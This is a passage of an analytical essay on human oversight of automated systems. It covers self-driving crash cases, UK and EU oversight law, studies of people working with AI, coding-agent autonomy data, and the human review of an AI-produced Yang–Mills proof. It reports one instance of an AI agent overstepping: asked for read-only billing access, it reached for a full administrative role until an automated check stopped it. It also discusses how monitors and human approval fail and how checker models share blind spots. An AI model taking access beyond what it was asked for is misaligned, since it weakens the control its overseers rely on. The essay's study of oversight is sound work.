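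Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, names Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, along with Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

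This case supports Elish only in part. Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, and prosecutors might well charge an ordinary driver who killed someone after looking at a phone for five seconds. But Uber had months to prevent the death, while she had only one chance. The lack of charges against anyone at Uber is better evidence for a moral crumple zone than the charge against Vasquez.

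### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he reached for a phone he had dropped. The car passed a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) reports that Tesla must pay more than $42 million in compensation for its share of the fault, and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury appears to have accepted that Autopilot was defective because drivers could use it on roads it wasn't designed for and it didn't do enough to keep them attentive. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, McGee had 23 Autopilot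 "strikeouts" in three months. A strikeout locks a driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip after repeated warnings, so the car had often detected signs that he wasn't paying attention.

Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million, according to Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025). Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge rejected Tesla's request to overturn the $243 million verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026. In July, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot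 crash verdict*. The limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million.

The best argument for Tesla is that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups supporting the appeal add that the features Tesla allegedly should have included were not standard in 2019: limits on where Autopilot works, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. But General Motors had sold a system with the first two since 2017, and such a system would not have switched on on that road. The jury had to judge whether McGee would probably have been more careful if he had known he was doing all the driving, or would have reached for the phone anyway.

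The case is partial evidence against a moral crumple zone. McGee had a great deal of control, and the jury gave him most of the fault. The jury also faulted the company's design choices, and because of the punitive damages, Tesla owes far more than a third of the victims' compensation. If the appeals court upholds the verdict, other manufacturers will have a strong financial reason to keep drivers attentive. But this was the first verdict of its kind against Tesla, which had had some success in blaming drivers before. The victims were also bystanders, so Tesla could not argue that they had misused the car.

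The two cases also involve different kinds of law. A civil jury can divide fault by percentages, and victims have a reason to pursue whoever can pay. Prosecutors have to prove that a particular defendant committed a crime, which is usually easier with a driver than with a company where many people made small decisions. In California, according to NHPR, prosecutors charged a Tesla driver with vehicular manslaughter after a crash on Autopilot killed two people in 2019. Moral crumple zones may therefore be more common in criminal law than in civil law, though a few cases aren't enough to establish that. Settlements make it harder to tell, because a company that settles, as Uber did, may pay a lot without a public finding about its share of the fault.

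### Deciding in advance who answers for the driving

A legislature can assign responsibility before a crash happens, as the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does for vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. To qualify, a vehicle must be able to drive legally, and at least as safely as careful and competent human drivers, without a person controlling or monitoring it.

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how it drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car is driving itself, she is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but she is still responsible for duties such as insurance and making sure that children wear seat belts. If the car asks her to take over, it must give her enough time to do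 so, and her immunity ends when that time runs out. On journeys that need no user-in-charge, such as robotaxi trips, a licensed operator is responsible for overseeing the vehicle, so the regulator can hold the operator responsible if a remote assistant makes a mistake, as the one in Michigan did about the school bus.

If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or suspend its authorisation, but the company doesn't simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. Companies and their senior managers can commit a crime by hiding safety information or giving false information. Victims claim from the vehicle's insurer under an earlier law, and the insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. These rules should get victims paid sooner, but a death caused by bad software might lead to no conviction. Some families would find that hard to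 accept, even if an investigation prevented more deaths than a prosecution would.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez or McGee. She was testing an unfinished system and he was using driver assistance, so both were legally the driver. The Act's marketing rules are more relevant to McGee's case, because they make it an offence to advertise driver assistance in a way that suggests the car can drive itself.

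As of late 2026, most of the Act's system is not yet operating. In June 2025, the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027. It also brought forward a permit scheme for small pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. On that timetable, no private driver in Britain can rely on the immunity yet.

### Laws that require a human overseer

The UK Act relieves a person of a supervising role that she probably couldn't perform well. The EU's AI Act does nearly the opposite for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. She must also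 be able to stay aware of her tendency to rely on the system too much. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Article 14 doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU safety rules.

These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, there will be little evidence of how well Article 14 works.

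Baum and Laux point out that Article 14 differs from the EU's data protection law, which many people read as requiring a person in the loop for certain important decisions. Article 14 requires someone on the loop who is prepared to intervene and able to do so effectively. The bank employee who signs everything is in the loop, but she provides no oversight in this sense. If the bank also makes her the overseer, she has to check a process that includes her own decisions. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem for the organisation to solve.

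The legal scholar Ben Green is more sceptical of such laws. In a 2022 paper, he examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies ask of them, because they defer to bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argues that the policies legitimise flawed systems, since an agency can adopt an algorithm it couldn't otherwise justify by promising that a person will check the results. If the algorithm harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who checked the results. A law meant to protect the public could therefore create a moral crumple zone.

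Defenders of oversight can reply that Green's evidence mostly concerns people who lacked what they needed to do the job. Baum and Laux argue that an overseer needs the right capacities, information and authority as well as the right position. Liu and Xu describe a similar ideal, meaningful human control, which began in debates about autonomous weapons. It requires that people can make informed choices in time to change the result.

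Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports of possible abuse to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and the staff were less likely to follow those scores, even though they didn't know about the fault. They had other information about each family and could override the score, although some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

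Green could accept all of this, because he doesn't need to show that oversight always fails. He proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they provide evidence that a particular form of oversight works and let the public review that evidence. This seems right. Article 14 lists the abilities an overseer should have, but a company could easily provide a stop button and a training course without testing whether the overseer catches mistakes.

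The burden of proof also matters after an accident. Liu and Xu think responsibility becomes clearer when people can prove that they met their reasonable duties of control, but an overseer may need the company's records to prove this. According to Marquette Law School, there were suggestions at the Benavides trial that Tesla had deleted data about the crash. Under a fairer rule, a company could blame its overseer only after showing that she could have prevented the harm.

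### Do people and AI decide better together?

The largest body of evidence on this is a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, which Wilson and colleagues cite. It covers 106 experiments published from 2020 to mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than people or AI alone, whichever did better.

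Two of the experiments show how much the result of combining people and AI depends on which is better at the task. In a bird identification experiment, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. This is probably because people who are good at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. Explaining the AI's answer to people made no clear difference. The losses from combining people and AI came mainly in decision tasks, which matter most for oversight. Creative tasks looked more promising, but they made up only about a tenth of the results.

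Newer studies have mixed results. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who used GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnosing written cases, compared with 74% for doctors who used conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. In their 2025 trial on treatment decisions, doctors who used GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those who didn't, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and if newer models outperform doctors by more, the earlier results suggest that doctors will find it harder to improve on the AI's performance.

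Changing which cases people see may be more useful than a rule that someone must approve every decision. In a Swedish trial with over 100,000 women, AI sorted breast scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. In results published in 2025, this approach detected 29% more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44% fewer readings. The trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added. But it gave them time for the scans most likely to need it, which an approval rule does not do.

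## Software agents: the same roles at a computer's speed

A programmer who uses a software agent has much the same choice as the hospitals in the Swedish trial. She can check every step the agent proposes, or focus on the steps most likely to need checking. But the agent may propose a new step every few seconds.

Suppose she wants Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a fault in an online shop. The agent reads the shop's files, edits some of them, runs tests, and tries again if they fail. She still has all four roles: she sets the goal, approves or refuses steps, supplies the passwords and tools the agent needs, and tells her colleagues what has changed.

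### Setting the goal

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used an AI model to classify the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what would count as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan.

A typical session had about four turns. In each turn, a person wrote an instruction and the agent took around ten actions. The Mars team directs its rover about once a day, whereas these users direct an agent every few minutes, so they lose much less time to a poor instruction.

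People who knew the subject got more out of each instruction. A novice's instruction led the agent to take about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert's. Novices reached verified success (backed by evidence such as passing tests) in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people rated intermediate or better. Knowing how to program mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An accountant who can state exactly which rules a script must enforce can direct the agent well without knowing the programming language.

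The AI model judged both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the user look more expert. The finding is still plausible, because an agent can't meet a requirement that nobody has mentioned.

### How long agents run alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed Claude Code's turns. A turn ended when the agent finished or asked a question, or when the user interrupted it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though that threshold then fell somewhat.

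The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so better models can't fully explain it. Users probably also came to trust the agent with longer tasks. Anthropic's own staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

Turn length differs from neglect time, because a 45-second turn may be a small job that the agent finished, and a faster model shortens turns without needing any more help. The study also timed only interactive sessions, and some agents now run for much longer. Nuro, one of the companies that replied to Senator Markey, has research agents that work overnight and return finished changes for people to review in the morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents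 for 88 hours, or about 100 years of agent time, to solve a famous problem about fluid flow.

Like a robotaxi, a software agent can request help. Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35% of its stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions).

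### Keeping tools and access working

Another 12% of Claude Code's stops were requests for missing passwords or other access. Someone has to renew that access when it expires, keep the test systems running, and repair a tool when the service it connects to changes. If the people who do this left, an agent would keep working until it needed access it didn't have.

Agents also maintain other software. Operating software, which includes installing new versions and monitoring systems, rose from 14% to 21% of Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. An agent could in principle maintain its own access too, but there is good reason to leave that to people. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, it tried to use a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check stopped it. An expired password is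 a nuisance, but renewing it gives a person the chance to decide whether the agent should have that access.

### From approving to interrupting

At the time of Anthropic's study of autonomy, Claude Code asked for approval for each action unless the user changed the settings. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. In Baum and Laux's terms, people tend to move from in the loop to on the loop as they gain experience.

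Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users are still watching. That's reasonable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, which doesn't count as an interruption. Once she switches to automatic approval, she can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so she could interrupt more often even if she pays less attention than before. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which could also lead to more interruptions.

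The study also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible.

For its August 2026 article on automatic approval, Anthropic tested how attentively people review approval requests. It had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

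The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed. Adding a person's approval to every action would therefore have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943, an increase of about half a percentage point in the share blocked. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. Even so, real users would have to catch such commands at more than six times the testers' rate to match the check.

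The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely, but he points out that the automated check lets 11% of dangerous actions through. That rate is high when a single action could delete a company's customer records. Anthropic made the check the default for many users in August but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

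Users approve 97% of requests for individual actions, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This suggests that people examine a plan more carefully than a single command in a long series, though a user may also reject a good plan because they prefer another approach. The difference is some of the best evidence that asking for approval less often can work better if the requests come at the right points.

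### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) are much less optimistic. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent gradually makes a person worse at supervising.

Part of the problem is that the user has to do her own work while checking an agent that produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than she can read them. She gets tired and starts approving by habit. She is also more likely to accept a suggestion if she sees it before forming her own view. Over time, she loses skill through lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned plant operators would.

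Mitchell and her colleagues think training could make this worse. Developers often treat users' approval as a sign that a model has done well. If tired users approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries. Errors then become harder to notice, and the next users approve even more.

The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven. The paper cites a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence includes programmers' accounts of how dull it is to supervise agents, and early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI. Much of the rest comes from older research on automation, including Bainbridge's. The paper describes a plausible mechanism for the training loop, which it calls "potential", but does not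 measure one.

Anthropic's test supports the claim about fatigue, since the testers caught fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on. It doesn't show a lasting loss of skill, because a tester might recover after a night's sleep. Researchers would have to follow the same people for months to measure a lasting loss.

Anthropic argues that people don't need to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters, and that a law requiring such approval might not improve safety. Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since they want developers to reserve approvals for actions that need human judgement, let people review related actions together, and leave routine checks to machines. But they doubt that someone who has stopped engaging with the work can still step in competently, so they also recommend that people regularly do the task without AI and write down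 their own view before seeing the agent's.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. The difference is real, but the high rejection rate for plans suggests that people can adapt at least by choosing what to scrutinise.

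The paper's most useful proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's work, much as the bank could do with its loan refusals. This could settle much of the disagreement. If experienced users who only interrupt catch more planted errors than users who approve each step, the move away from approvals is an improvement. The paper acknowledges that employers could misuse such tests to judge their staff.

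### When the checker shares the agent's blind spots

Replacing a tired person with an automated check creates another risk if the same kind of model does the work and checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, expresses it with a formula:

share of tasks with an undetected flaw = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two rates

The covariance is positive when the agent makes the most mistakes on the same tasks where the checker misses the most. Suppose the agent introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the checker misses 10% of flaws. If the two rates are unrelated, 1% of tasks end with an undetected flaw. If instead one task in ten is hard, and both rates are 55% on hard tasks and 5% on easy ones, both still average 10% across tasks, but 3.25% of tasks end with an undetected flaw.

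Ghanem hypothesizes that models of the same family fail together when they build, defend and test software. He also notes that a person who reads the machine's verdict first isn't an independent checker either. Different kinds of tools can restore some independence, including formal proof, in which a program checks every logical step. He thinks people still have to decide what the software should do, answer for it, and be able to stop it. Mathematics is a good place to examine this division of work because a formal checker can do so much of the checking.

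### The Yang–Mills proof

Yang–Mills theory, which dates from 1954, describes three of the four fundamental forces. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists use the theory successfully with approximations, but nobody had proved that the exact quantum theory makes mathematical sense. In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that the pure theory, which leaves out matter, is well defined in four dimensions.

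People chose the problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute had made it the first part of one of its million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and someone at OpenAI decided to attempt it. The company has said little about how the work went, but its proof about fluid flow a month earlier may be a guide. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* says OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents in that case.

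The agents also needed preparation that mathematicians had done over decades. To prove that a quantum theory exists, one must first state the conditions it has to satisfy. Mathematical physicists had worked out such conditions and shown that simpler theories meet them. For example, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that a theory of particles that don't interact satisfies one standard set of conditions. OpenAI's proof may not have used this result.

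OpenAI sent its proof to David Gross, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist who made an important discovery about Yang–Mills theory. Gross formed a committee with Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe is a leading figure in making such theories mathematically rigorous, and Douglas had followed progress on this problem for 20 years.

The proof came in two forms, an informal version and a version for Lean, a program that checks proofs. *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026) gives the length of the informal version as 1,147 pages. Lean checks that each step follows from the definitions and earlier steps, but not that the definitions mean what people think they mean. Suppose an agent has to prove that its program sorts lists, but the formal statement requires only that the output be in order. A program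 that always returns an empty list would satisfy that statement, and Lean would correctly accept the proof.

The five-member committee found a milder version of this problem. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard part is establishing whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. Earlier in November, Douglas and colleagues had reported that they were also comparing the definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the formal version with the informal one.

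So the agents produced a correct proof, the checker confirmed its logic, and people made sure it proved what OpenAI had announced. The same division of work applies more widely. OpenAI had released 722 other mathematics papers in October, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, says such code is valuable evidence, but people need to test AI-generated code before relying on it.

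The committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. The committee didn't name that work in its statement, but it treated fair attribution as part of the review, alongside correctness. The missing credit doesn't make the proof less valid, but readers need to know where the ideas came from, and the people who did the earlier work deserve recognition. If they left the field, there might be nobody to do the work that the next proof would build on.

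The committee considered both shortcomings a good reason to hold such material for a short, fixed period and release it with an explanation. Many mathematicians had objected to the wait, and the committee accepted that it shouldn't both set and apply a policy of delay. It released the remaining material on 25 November, before finishing its assessment.

People who direct thousands of agents also create work for others, who have to check and explain the results. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM 2026) complained about OpenAI's October papers that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done". Its members spent weeks checking a proof they had neither expected nor requested.

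AI-written proofs can be hard to explain, even for an expert. Yuen, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, describes an OpenAI proof that starts where his own paper stopped. He thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon, but he still would not know why anyone would try that approach or what else it could prove. For *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026), people developed the main ideas themselves and had AI models prove seven of the smaller results, which they reviewed one at a time. They can explain why their proof works because they came up with the approach.

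### How much paid work agents can finish

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5% of projects. That score is more than a year old, so it is a poor guide to today's agents.

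Even a much higher score would leave people with a lot to do. An agent that managed 40% would still fall short of a professional on three projects in five, and a client would have to find out which ones. Suppose each project would take a freelancer ten hours, and the client tries the agent first on every project and hires a freelancer whenever the result isn't good enough. On average, this saves four hours of a freelancer's time per project. If someone needs two hours to check each result, the net saving falls to two hours, and if checking takes more than four hours, it takes more time than the agent saves. At the 2.5% success rate of 2025, any check longer than 15 minutes would have taken more time than the agent saved.

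This calculation assumes that a failed attempt is worthless, although a freelancer might be able to repair it. It also leaves out the time a client would spend checking a freelancer's work, and it assumes that the agent gives no warning when it is likely to fail. A reliable warning would let the client send those projects straight to a freelancer, so it could be worth a good deal even if the agent's score stayed the same.

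The score also leaves out the work done before and after each project. A client has decided what she wants and described it before the agent starts. If the work turns out to be wrong six months later, she will need someone to explain what happened and fix it.
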